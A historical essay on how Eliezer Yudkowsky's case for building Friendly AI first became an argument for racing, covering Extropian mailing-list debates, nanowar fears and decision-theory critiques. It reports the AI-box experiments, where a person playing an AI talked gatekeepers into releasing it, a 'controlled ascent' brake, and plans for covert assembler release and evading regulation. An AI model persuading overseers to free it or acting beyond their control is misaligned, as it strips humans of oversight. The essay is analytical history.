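# The argument for building Friendly AI first: how a safety case became a reason to hurry

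## The people, the ideas and the shape of the argument

According to the race argument, someone will build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) whatever anybody does, and an AI built without care would probably be a catastrophe, so people who take the danger seriously should build one first. The argument took shape between about 1998 and 2001 among a small circle of technology enthusiasts on e-mail lists. Its main author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American then around twenty. Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which went on to build advanced AI, later gave versions of the argument as a reason for starting their companies. The danger that its supporters hoped to get ahead of changed over time, from a war fought with nanotechnology to careless AI builders and then to rival companies and countries.

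### Extropians and Singularitarians

The circle grew out of the Extropian movement, which took its name from an invented opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, co-edited the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, in a run of 50 copies. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who had friends in the movement but did not share its politics, writes in *The Extropian Creed* that an e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California. Most discussion took place on the list, whose archive holds 256,000 messages spanning 20 years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More named the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and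 Yudkowsky among the participants. More, Yudkowsky and two other veterans of the list were still debating the future of AI at an online meeting reported in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

The Extropians shared a faith in technology and a dislike of government. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, listed five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, meaning free markets and voluntary cooperation in place of central control. He favored "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies and, two sentences later, "surging ahead", without saying what to do when those conflict. He also rejected all coercion, even for the good of the whole. People with these commitments were unlikely to ask a government to ban a dangerous technology.

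Yudkowsky joined them as a teenager. Born in 1979, he wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* at seventeen, going by the dates in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his outlook to a book of technological optimism that he read at nine, and to his father, who used to say that modern regulators would have outlawed the automobile to protect the saddle industry. His optimism first weakened in 1997 or 1998, when he noticed fellow enthusiasts arguing that nanotechnology would be easy to manage and realized that it could end the human species. He decided that AI had to be built before nanotechnology, and as fast as possible. Ten years later, he remarked that he had already been planning to do this and that the danger had given him a different reason.

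He was also very sure of himself. In September 1998, in the thread *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he gave this reason for expecting smarter-than-human intelligence to arrive: "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

In March 1999 a separate Singularitarian mailing list opened under Yudkowsky's control. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating a greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". Discussions on the list led, according to Goertzel, to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its stated purpose on tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

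### What the words meant

"Singularity" had several meanings even then. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Max More used the word for a general acceleration of technology and society. Yudkowsky's circle used it more narrowly, for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and its consequences, which is the sense that matters here.

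The underlying idea dates back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently clever machine could improve its own intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarizes Good's idea as a process in which each gain would help the machine find the next, until it had left people far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky proposed to start one with a seed AI, which *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described as a program that starts out dumber than a human but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it has gained to do so again. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that caught on a little later, means an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. A seed AI begins well short of AGI and, if it works, goes well past it.

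How quickly AI passes human ability matters a great deal. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it that is too fast for rivals to catch up. Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Yudkowsky (1996) gave an early sketch of why in *Nanotechnology*, a message to a stranger. He assumed that computers double in power every eighteen months, and that once they take over the research, each doubling takes eighteen months of their own subjective time. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... adds up to 36 months, which is why he had computing power going "to infinity" three years after computers match human researchers.

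He put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12. He gave only the result, but the steps can be filled in. A 100,000-fold gap is between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years, and three more years bring the Singularity to roughly 2025. In the same message he called these arguments "totally implausible", too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another. They show what the circle found natural to imagine, but he was not offering them as a forecast to rely on.

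Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity. His 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, explains "Friendly" as "benevolent". The usual word today is "aligned".

The other technology that concerned the list's members was molecular nanotechnology, molecule-scale machines that could assemble almost anything, including copies of themselves. In the grey goo scenario, the machines copy themselves uncontrollably and consume everything in reach. Nanowar is war fought with such machines. In a November 1999 thread, *NANO: Custom molecules*, Yudkowsky dismissed grey goo because "any half-sane designer" could build systems that were not vulnerable to it. But good engineering could not prevent deliberate attacks. He had been reading about 1914 and the Third Reich, and had become convinced that people would develop the weapons and then use them. He agreed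 that if AI came first, it could develop nanotechnology and humanity would have a fighting chance.

Ten months earlier, a message to the Extropian list titled *Major Technologies* described grey goo as the likely outcome, after naive researchers gave away too much. It gave the same practical advice, that once nanotechnology could make the hardware for a seed AI, someone must attempt a Singularity "immediately, before anything can go wrong".

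### To hurry or to hold back

Around 2000, a person who believed in the Singularity could try to bring it about as fast as possible or hold back until people knew how to make it safe.

Yudkowsky favored moving quickly. In the *Principles*, he argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the only choice was which came first. He preferred a superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience. He also wanted to prevent deaths. By his figure, 150,000 people die every day, and he expected a good Singularity to stop this. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them. This would be a reason to hurry even without competitors, so it is separate from the argument about a race, though he often made the two together.

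Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, agreed that AI might arrive suddenly but drew the opposite lesson. In the thread *Keeping AI at bay*, Leitl (2001) reasoned that hardware was improving much faster than people's ability to write software for it, leaving more and more computing power underused. An AI might therefore emerge "relatively explosively", before anyone had learned to copy a human mind into a computer (which the list called uploading). He wanted to make the world less vulnerable first. He thought anything that big and fast, growing exponentially and with an agenda of its own, was dangerous whatever it wanted. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in the same thread with links to his pages on Friendly AI. The two men disagreed much less about how powerful such a machine would be than about whether careful design could determine what it would want.

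Others hoped to raise human intelligence first, by biological or technical means, an approach known as intelligence augmentation (IA). In a July 1999 thread, *IA vs. AI*, one participant wondered why such fierce individualists were "so eager to throw themselves at the mercy of some machine". Someone replied that, at current rates, nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, transhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, and that ordinary people would be able to upload by 2060. For everyone to wait and upload together, somebody would have to prevent nanowar for 45 years, stop anyone from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. The respondent thought this about as likely as abolishing war and drug use.

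The most thorough way of holding back is relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a dangerous technology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed it in 2000 for genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that six billion people "do not and will not agree" to forgo the benefits and weapons these technologies could bring. He noted that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect.

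Yudkowsky opposed bans even on nanotechnology, though he expected it to cause a short planetwide war. He thought a ban in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one technology would soon grow into a law against all of them, including AI. He accepted limits on the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, but he called suppressing their development suicide.

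### The argument in five premises

The race argument is usually stated in a single sentence. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected AGI builders to reply that if you delay to work on safety, projects that don't care about safety at all "will beat you to the punch", and he added that he used to say such things himself. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

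1. Someone will build a smarter-than-human AI.
2. The first to succeed decides the outcome for everyone.
3. A careless builder's AI would probably be disastrous.
4. A careful team can win without giving up its care.
5. Nobody can stop everyone.

The claim that someone will build AI is separate from the claim that nobody can stop everyone. A person might well expect AI to arrive if the world carries on as it is, and still think laws, treaties or persuasion could prevent it. Yudkowsky believed both claims. He wrote in the *Principles* that if humanity lasted another thousand years, someone would create an AI or start re-engineering brains "no matter what safeguards are in place".

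If a hard takeoff carries an AI from human level to far beyond it in days, the first project to succeed decides the outcome, because no other project has time to finish. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that the first group to develop the technology would go on to rule the universe, because forces on that scale would dwarf the differences between one set of humans and another. He thought the AI's own goals were what mattered. In June 2002, in the thread *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, he counted a Friendly seed AI as a success and a hostile one as an extermination, whoever had built it. A Singularitarian therefore did not need to be the one who succeeded, and Yudkowsky wrote that the community had no place for a person who would count another's success as a failure.

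The institute became best known for claiming that a careless AI builder would probably cause disaster. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (Goertzel, 2010), which rejects this claim, reconstructs it as the view that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff, and that the result would probably be terrible for people. The 2000 version of the argument has the same form, but the danger is often a war fought with nanotechnology, so Friendly AI has to be built before the weapons rather than before another team's AI.

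The easiest premise to leave unsaid is that a careful team can win. For that to happen, safety work must be quick enough, or the team's lead large enough, that the team still finishes first.

Suppose all five hold, and somebody cares only about safety. Let *q* be the chance that things go well if a careless builder wins, *p* the chance if the careful team wins, and *w* the chance that the careful team wins if it enters. Staying out gives a good outcome with probability *q*. Entering gives *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*, which is better by *w*(*p* − *q*). With made-up figures of 50 percent for *p*, 5 percent for *q* and 20 percent for *w*, entering raises the chance of a good outcome from 5 percent to 14 percent. If the team hurries and doubles its chance of winning to 40 percent, the chance of a good outcome rises to 23 percent. The cautious person should therefore want the same thing as an enthusiast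 for speed, which is for the team to enter and move quickly.

That sum depends on every premise. Because someone will build the AI and nobody can stop everyone, there is no third option in which the world waits. Because the first success decides the outcome, either *p* or *q* applies and later projects do not matter. The danger of carelessness keeps *q* low, and the careful team's ability to stay careful lets *w* rise without lowering *p*. The sum also depends on an assumption missing from the list of five, that nobody else speeds up or cuts corners in response when the careful team joins the race.

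## Racing nanotechnology, 1998–2000

When Yudkowsky first argued for building AI quickly, he was worried about nanotechnology rather than other people's AI. In December 1998 he told the Extropian mailing list that he was in a hurry mainly "to beat the nanotechnologists". If nuclear war did not kill everyone in 2000, he wrote, grey goo would do it a few years later. He saw no point in trying to slow nanotechnology down, since that would only mean that Saddam Hussein got it instead of Zyvex, an American company trying to build molecular machines.

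Billy Brown, who quoted this message in his reply, had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialized assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, would have more components than a space shuttle. Until someone found a way around that design problem, he expected progress to come in small steps, with no group getting far ahead of the others. If no group can get far ahead, no single project decides the outcome for everyone, and the race argument also loses its second premise.

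Brown also disliked the proposed rescue. Yudkowsky had asked whether people trusted humans more than AIs, and said he might trust himself and two others but would trust an AI over any of them. Brown replied that he did not trust any single being with unlimited power. He would rather see a large community of near equals reach the Singularity together, because its members could restrain one another.

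### A thirty percent chance

In January 1999, in *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky was still worried about grey goo and about a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. He suggested that Zyvex have strong security, that its researchers work in threes and take the best available truth tests, and that the equipment ideally sit on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he thought that unlikely. He expected the question to be over by 2025, or by 2005 at the earliest and 2040 at the latest. Brown answered that the people at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studied nanotechnology, took grey goo seriously and had thought a good deal about how to avoid it.

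By March, Yudkowsky was writing about nanowar instead. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less" in a message that den Otter, another list regular, quoted and disputed. His most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, and he expected nanowar before 2015. On the most optimistic schedule, Elisson, the seed AI he was designing, would be ready in 2006, but nanowar could come as early as 2003. Nanowar came first on both sets of dates, so AI could arrive in time only if AI research went well and the weapons came late.

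He added that, from an altruistic point of view, he would not have cared whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He wanted to hurry because each extra year gave humanity another chance to destroy itself. He did not give the daily death toll or his grandparents as reasons here, though he stressed both in the *Principles* nine months later.

Den Otter disagreed, and thought nanotechnology was less dangerous than a Power, the list's word for a mind far beyond the human level. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a Power would have everyone at its mercy. He wanted to escape to Mars when the trouble started and delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become a Power himself.

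Another reader, Lyle Burkhead, thought both men sounded as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. Yudkowsky agreed with him about the Mars colony but defended his own forecast. If there was obviously a 1 percent chance of Earth being destroyed, he asked, why could there not be a 10, 70 or 95 percent chance? He wrote that no "mysterious protective field" kept people from dying of their own mistakes. That is a fair answer to someone who finds the idea absurd, but it gives no reason for choosing 70 percent over 1 percent, and the case for racing is far weaker at 1 percent.

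### Why not slow nanotechnology down?

The obvious alternative was to delay the weapons. In September 1999 a list member, Edwin Evans, asked whether Yudkowsky would really object if governments banned assemblers, since a ban might work on a technology that took so much money and organization to develop. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) repeated that a ban would only hand the technology to worse people. He added that people who feared different technologies would be so busy sabotaging each other that goo or insane Powers would kill them all. A ban on AI would also drive projects into secrecy, where nobody outside could supervise them or catch their mistakes.

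Den Otter pointed out that governments had done well to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky conceded this, since he objected only to suppressing research. Once Zyvex had nanotechnology, he would favor "their immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could get it. He thought the United States should have done the same when it had nuclear weapons, though he doubted that Zyvex would have the resources. He did not think laws or treaties could stop everyone, but he made an exception for the first owner of a sufficiently powerful technology, who he thought could and should.

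### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropian list on January 1, 2000. The target date was 2010, assuming work began soon. The *Plan* defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that sterilized the Earth and ended intelligent life in the solar system. A war that killed billions but left some survivors would "probably" be at least a partial failure.

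He derived the target from a set of dates he called CRNS, for "current rate, no Singularity". A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its present pace, without help from the other technologies in the set. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine article in which Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, predicted 2015. After adjusting for progress since then, he gave a 95 percent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2012. He then moved the 50 percent date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and large investments. His date for AI was 2020. His date for uploading was 2040, which he had explained on the list came from a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle.

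Nanotechnology was therefore about ten years ahead of AI and thirty years ahead of uploading. Yudkowsky thought money could speed up AI research fairly easily, so a determined effort might make up ten years. He considered it basically impossible to make up thirty, especially since uploading was also harder to speed up. That left AI, which had to be built by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

He thought a single project could not move that fast, so he proposed to start an industry. Volunteers would build open-source AI tools that made ordinary software cheaper to write, companies would adopt and improve the tools for profit, and the industry would grow as quickly as the Web had. He allowed four years to start a gold rush and six for everything else, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic. He guessed that the work could begin with about $100,000 and that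 $300,000 would fund it for three years.

Near the end, the institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer it could find to run Elisson, and keep a small nanotechnology lab in its basement with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to turn this equipment into full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days. Its assemblers would then spread through the world in secret, multiplying until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. He hoped to prevent a nanotechnological war by getting self-replicating machines first, but whether releasing them would help or harm people depended entirely on the AI's goals.

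He admitted that he had trouble picturing how the war he was trying to prevent would unfold, and that he had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each stage. He expected powerful organizations to develop the weapons at full speed, use them for blackmail or attack, and try to keep them from everyone else, while individuals inside and outside those organizations tried to seize control. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lacked them. This is a plausible reason to worry, but it is not enough to support the date that the *Plan* needed.

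Still, Yudkowsky expected a war with nanoweapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, and he concluded that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". The previous summer, Den Otter had told the list that building a seed AI and hoping it would be benevolent was reckless to the point of being suicidal. Yudkowsky had replied that he used almost exactly those words about trying to slow the Singularity down.

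The same reasoning shaped his attitude to government. He thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States, but he wanted Singularitarians to oppose any attempt to regulate it and to evade the rules if they passed. He thought the project should store its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He also thought it might have to go underground, with programmers submitting code anonymously. The easiest and safest path, in his view, was one where politicians did not interfere, technophobes were worrying about something else, and hardware vendors believed in the cause or chose to overlook it, but he doubted that this path was available. Four months earlier he had objected to bans because they would deprive AI projects of public supervision, yet this path would have allowed very little of it.

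Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. He wanted some people to survive in space stations, since he expected any survivors to build an AI eventually. But he thought the best preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, ready to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. By his figures, the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by examining two billion moves per second to Kasparov's two. A seed AI might likewise make up for a lack of cleverness by searching far more possibilities. If that worked, the dangerous period would last only from the first nanotechnology to the first nanocomputers. His main plan, even if nanotechnology came first, was therefore still to build AI as fast as possible.

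### Choosing between futures

In an appendix, Yudkowsky set out a rule for choosing actions, which he called navigation. List the futures that an action might lead to, multiply the probability of each future by its value, and add up the results:

value of an action = sum over all futures of (probability of the future, given the action) × (value of the future)

The best action is the one with the highest total. In his example, action 1 has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanowar, a 50 percent chance of leading to a Singularity, and a 20 percent chance of leading to neither. For action 2, the chances are 20, 45, and 35 percent. Which action is better depends on how bad nanowar is.

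| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a Singularity | 50% | 45% |
| Chance of nanowar | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of neither | 20% | 35% |
| Total if a Singularity is worth 1 and all else 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Total if nanowar is worth −1 instead | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Someone who cares only about reaching a Singularity should choose action 1, but someone who thinks nanowar is as bad as a Singularity is good should choose action 2. The totals for the two actions are equal when nanowar is worth −0.5.

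Yudkowsky wrote that he had never done this arithmetic. He thought it was enough to get the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten, and that if small changes in the assumptions changed the answer, navigation was the wrong tool for the decision. His own example fails that test, because moving the value of nanowar from −0.4 to −0.6 changes which action to take.

Giving a score of 0 to futures with neither a Singularity nor a war treats them as a stable outcome, but Yudkowsky believed that there was no stable outcome, and that life as we know it ends either when people blow themselves up or when they invent better minds. If the world instead faces the same odds again whenever neither happens, until one of them does, action 1 leads to a Singularity in 50 of every 80 settled cases, or 62.5 percent, and action 2 in 45 of every 65, or about 69 percent. Action 2 is then better even for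 someone who cares only about reaching a Singularity. An action that makes both a Singularity and a war less likely in the short run can improve the eventual chance of a Singularity, because that chance depends on how likely a Singularity is relative to a war. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a preference for speed does not follow from the rule alone.

The rule gave Yudkowsky a reason not to sabotage rival AI efforts. Someone who believed that uploaded humans would make nicer superintelligences than AIs would might want to obstruct AI research so that uploading came first. But fighting between the two camps would delay both technologies and make nanowar more likely, and he did not think a slightly better Singularity could be worth that. The advice made sense as long as any AI arriving before nanowar counted as a good outcome. It would be much harder to defend for anyone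 who thought that some AI projects would themselves be catastrophic.

### The missing bad Singularity

The example has one entry for "Singularity", with the same value whatever the new mind does next, and none for a Singularity that turns out badly.

Yudkowsky had considered that a superintelligence might kill everyone. In a March 1999 message that Brown quoted, he called the way superintelligences would treat humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip". In October a list member, Xiaoguang Li, summarized the argument for building a Power (a superintelligence) before nanowar, then objected that the chance of a Power finding people insignificant was more than 99 percent. Yudkowsky accepted the summary but put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity between 10 and 60 percent. His earlier estimate of 30 percent seems to be the chance of lasting until a Singularity. If so, combining it with the 50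 percent estimate from March gives a 15 percent chance that people survive both the wait and the result.

Even with these odds, he could defend not being picky. He thought AI had a 50 percent chance of a good result and, even after allowing for everything that had to happen first, offered about ten times as much chance of a happy outcome as all the alternatives combined. A perfectly safe route to superintelligence would be a better choice only if it was more than half as likely as AI to arrive before the war. Uploading, thirty years behind nanotechnology, was nowhere near that likely.

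But the same calculation also supports careful AI work. If safety research could raise the chance of a good result from 50 to 75 percent, it would be worth doing even if the delay cut the chance of beating nanowar by almost a third. Yudkowsky left this out because he did not think anybody could change the odds. He told Li that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing stood in their way, not because people had "mounted a heroic effort". Fixed 50 percent odds halve the value of a Singularity under either action. Action 1 still wins, by 0.25 to 0.225, as long as every other outcome is worth 0. But if human extinction by AI and nanowar each count as −1, the totals become −0.30 and −0.20, and action 2 leads by twice as much as when only nanowar counted as −1.

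This rested on a belief that greater intelligence brings better morality. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) described where the belief came from. His parents used to tell him that experience mattered more than intelligence, and he came to think that anyone who played intelligence down did not understand it. When someone objected that cleverness has nothing to do with goodness, he took this for denial. He felt sure that a superintelligence would be supermoral, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and because nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee.

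Nick Bostrom, who would argue in 2002 for getting superintelligence early, challenged this on the list in December 1998. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and said that a sufficiently intelligent being might well recognize what is good but would not necessarily act on it. He wanted to build in strong moral drives that valued human survival highly, and to take as many precautions as there was time for. He agreed that sooner was better as a rule of thumb, but not in every case.

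Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer, because nobody could foresee the consequences of a fixed set of values. An AI with orders to preserve humans, and too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He thought programmers should build an AI that looks for correct answers rather than one that is given a particular set of them. He even said it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans. He also held that delay always did harm, though circumstances could affect how much.

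Yudkowsky had a point about rigid rules. A very powerful machine with a badly specified value could do terrible harm, and Bostrom had not explained how to specify one well. But Yudkowsky's alternative assumed that correct moral answers exist, that an AI would find them, and that finding them would make it act on them. Bostrom had questioned the last assumption, and Yudkowsky's reply did not show that it was true.

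Yudkowsky also had an argument meant to make the question unnecessary, which he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It held that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero and no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to find it for them. Building one is therefore right in every case where anything is right. Anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing is right, and they have no reason not to build it in either case.

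The argument leaves out the possibility that some things really are better than others and the superintelligence does not care. Human extinction could then be a loss with no higher purpose. Yudkowsky's title gives his later verdict, but around 2000 he was prepared to follow the reasoning a long way. He wrote in the *Principles* that even a Singularity certain to exterminate everyone, himself included, might be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. By the April 2001 edition he was less certain. He recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical", and that being super-ethical would look like kindness and love. He still thought the first belief was probably true, but he now marked the second "unknown".

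### What became of the dates

After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the *Plan* calling large parts of it obsolete. He now believed a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought, so he planned for a private research team to build it, with the open-source industry as a fallback.

There was no nanowar in 2003 or by 2015, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared therefore missed both his 2010 date and the whole range from 2002 to 2020, to which he had given 95 percent probability. Brown's view that design would be the bottleneck has held up much better. No seed AI took off between 2005 and 2010, or in 2020. *AI 2040*, a scenario from 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. On that schedule, Yudkowsky's CRNS date for AI was ten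 years too early, a smaller miss than his date for nanotechnology. He had expected AI to arrive a decade after nanotechnology, but AI is now ahead.

His CRNS date for uploading, 2040, is still to come. He had rejected uploading because he thought it could not possibly arrive before the war, and he had dismissed delay for the same reason. People could have spent the first twenty years of the century working out how to make AI safe before nanotechnology arrived.

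## Adding safety without slowing down, 2000–2002

In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought nobody was in a position to be choosy about what kind of Singularity they got. By July he had made a choice, and the Singularity Institute, which opened on July 27, was to build a *Friendly* AI. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it kept that purpose on its tax filings through 2006.

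The founders were still in a hurry. In October 2000, in an introduction on the institute's website, they guessed that their AI would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had told the Extropian list that he would like to finish by 2005. He had given 2020 as the date by which other researchers would "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". The founders had added a demanding new requirement to the project, but their best guess was the same as his 2010 target in the *Plan* or slightly earlier.

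The founders were also more confident about the result. A year after Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity at 60 percent at best, they wrote that an AI of their design would be friendly to humanity, and that the institute would not exist if they thought otherwise.

In April 2001 the Singularity Institute obtained tax-exempt status and began taking donations. Yudkowsky's announcement, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, said the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first transhuman AI. He added that it was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". The institute was trying to make the first such AI safe both by building it and by influencing other projects in case one of them built it first.

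### Goals instead of restraints

Yudkowsky explained how to make an AI Friendly in *Creating Friendly AI*, which he finished in June 2001. It was about 280 pages long and opened with a line of praise from Eric Drexler, whose field was nanotechnology. The institute hoped to build AI before nanotechnology was developed.

In the questions and answers at the back, he defined an unfriendly AI as "An AI that starts killing people." He ruled out safeguards that relied on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because a self-improving AI would outgrow them. He also thought designers should assume nobody could restrain it by force. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote, so safety had to come from what the AI wanted. His AI would treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence of what they were trying to describe, not as orders. As it grew smarter,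 it could notice and correct their mistakes, even in its own source code.

In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky tested the alternative of keeping an AI locked up. He played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out, and he succeeded with both volunteers. Two people are not much evidence about people in general, but an AI more persuasive than Yudkowsky would presumably do at least as well.

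In 1998 he had told Bostrom it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans. He now thought that programmers could affect how a superintelligence turned out and that humanity's future depended on their doing so. But he still saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence", provided that power corrupts only humans.

He expected such an AI to become "one underlying operating system for the Solar System", which would stop people from attacking or torturing one another. He compared a future with many independent superintelligences to turning over cards from a deck. Most might be good, but sooner or later an aggressor would appear and swallow everyone who lacked perfect defenses. On this view the first superintelligence could, and probably should, decide the outcome for everyone, which made being first more important.

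The design included a brake called controlled ascent. In one example, a counter records the AI's unsupervised improvements to itself. At 50,000, the AI stops seeking further growth and calls its programmers. If growth continues past 51,000, it goes into stasis until they arrive. But Yudkowsky wanted any controlled ascent to be fast, so that a project that ignored Friendliness would gain little by skipping it. The time it took had to be small compared with the differences in speed between projects. How long a team could spend on checks therefore depended on its lead over its nearest rival, even if the AI needed much longer. A team a year ahead might spend a few weeks, while a team a week ahead could spare only a few hours.

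### How long safety would take

Yudkowsky thought that a team could be safe and still win because safety would add little programming. He granted that Friendly AI might take great depth of understanding, even compared with building an AI at all, but he predicted that even a "go-for-broke" project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He thought a careless rival "should not have a huge advantage", and that differences in funding or in the researchers' ability would probably matter more.

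If he was right, Friendliness would add at most a tenth to the work, so a team that needed eight years to build an AI would need less than ten months more to build a Friendly one. But he counted only the hours needed to put a theory of Friendliness into practice. Finding a theory that worked might take years, and if that is the hard part, his estimate leaves out most of the work.

He also described conditions in which safety would be harder to achieve. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line, far above human level in 2001 but sinking as computers improved. The AI projects were a row of peaks below it, and AI would arrive when the line touched the tallest. If that happened soon, only the cleverest researchers could succeed, and he hoped they would be clever enough to handle Friendliness too. Faster computers would not make Friendliness any easier, but they would let less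 able people build an AI, until any good hacker might do it and eventually someone might do it by accident.

With a large enough surplus of computing power, researchers could breed AIs by directed evolution instead of designing them. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and would take most of the programmers' effort, so any project that "cheated" by leaving it out would finish first. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". Today's developers train AI systems with enormous computing power and do not design the results by hand, which is closer to this scenario than to the one in which Friendliness takes little extra effort.

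He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough, arguing that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make Friendliness any easier to develop. That is a good reason to start the research early, but not to finish the AI early. He treated the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness as constant, but people can improve a theory and pass it on, and he expected to improve his own "with time and experience". Waiting helps if understanding of safety spreads faster than the ability to build an AI, and he did not show that it would spread more slowly.

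### Bill Joy and his critics

Three months before the institute opened, Bill Joy drew the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts. In an essay in *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that intelligent robots seemed possible by 2030 and that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He thought proposals to escape into space or build defensive shields would fail or create new dangers. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic course, even if that meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

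Joy drew on the history of the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer's team began building it for fear that Hitler would get one first, and continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thought the most likely reason was the momentum the project had built up. He warned that an arms race might be the greatest risk of the new technologies too, because "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it".

His example of successful relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons would be very hard to create the first time, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them, so the United States was safer without them. The same reasoning applies to a careful AI team, whose discoveries might save careless rivals years of work. But biological weapons are a poor example of a ban that everyone obeyed, because the Soviet Union signed the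 1972 convention against them and went on to run a large secret weapons program.

Joy admitted enforcement would be difficult. Companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary commercial uses, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to expose colleagues who broke it.

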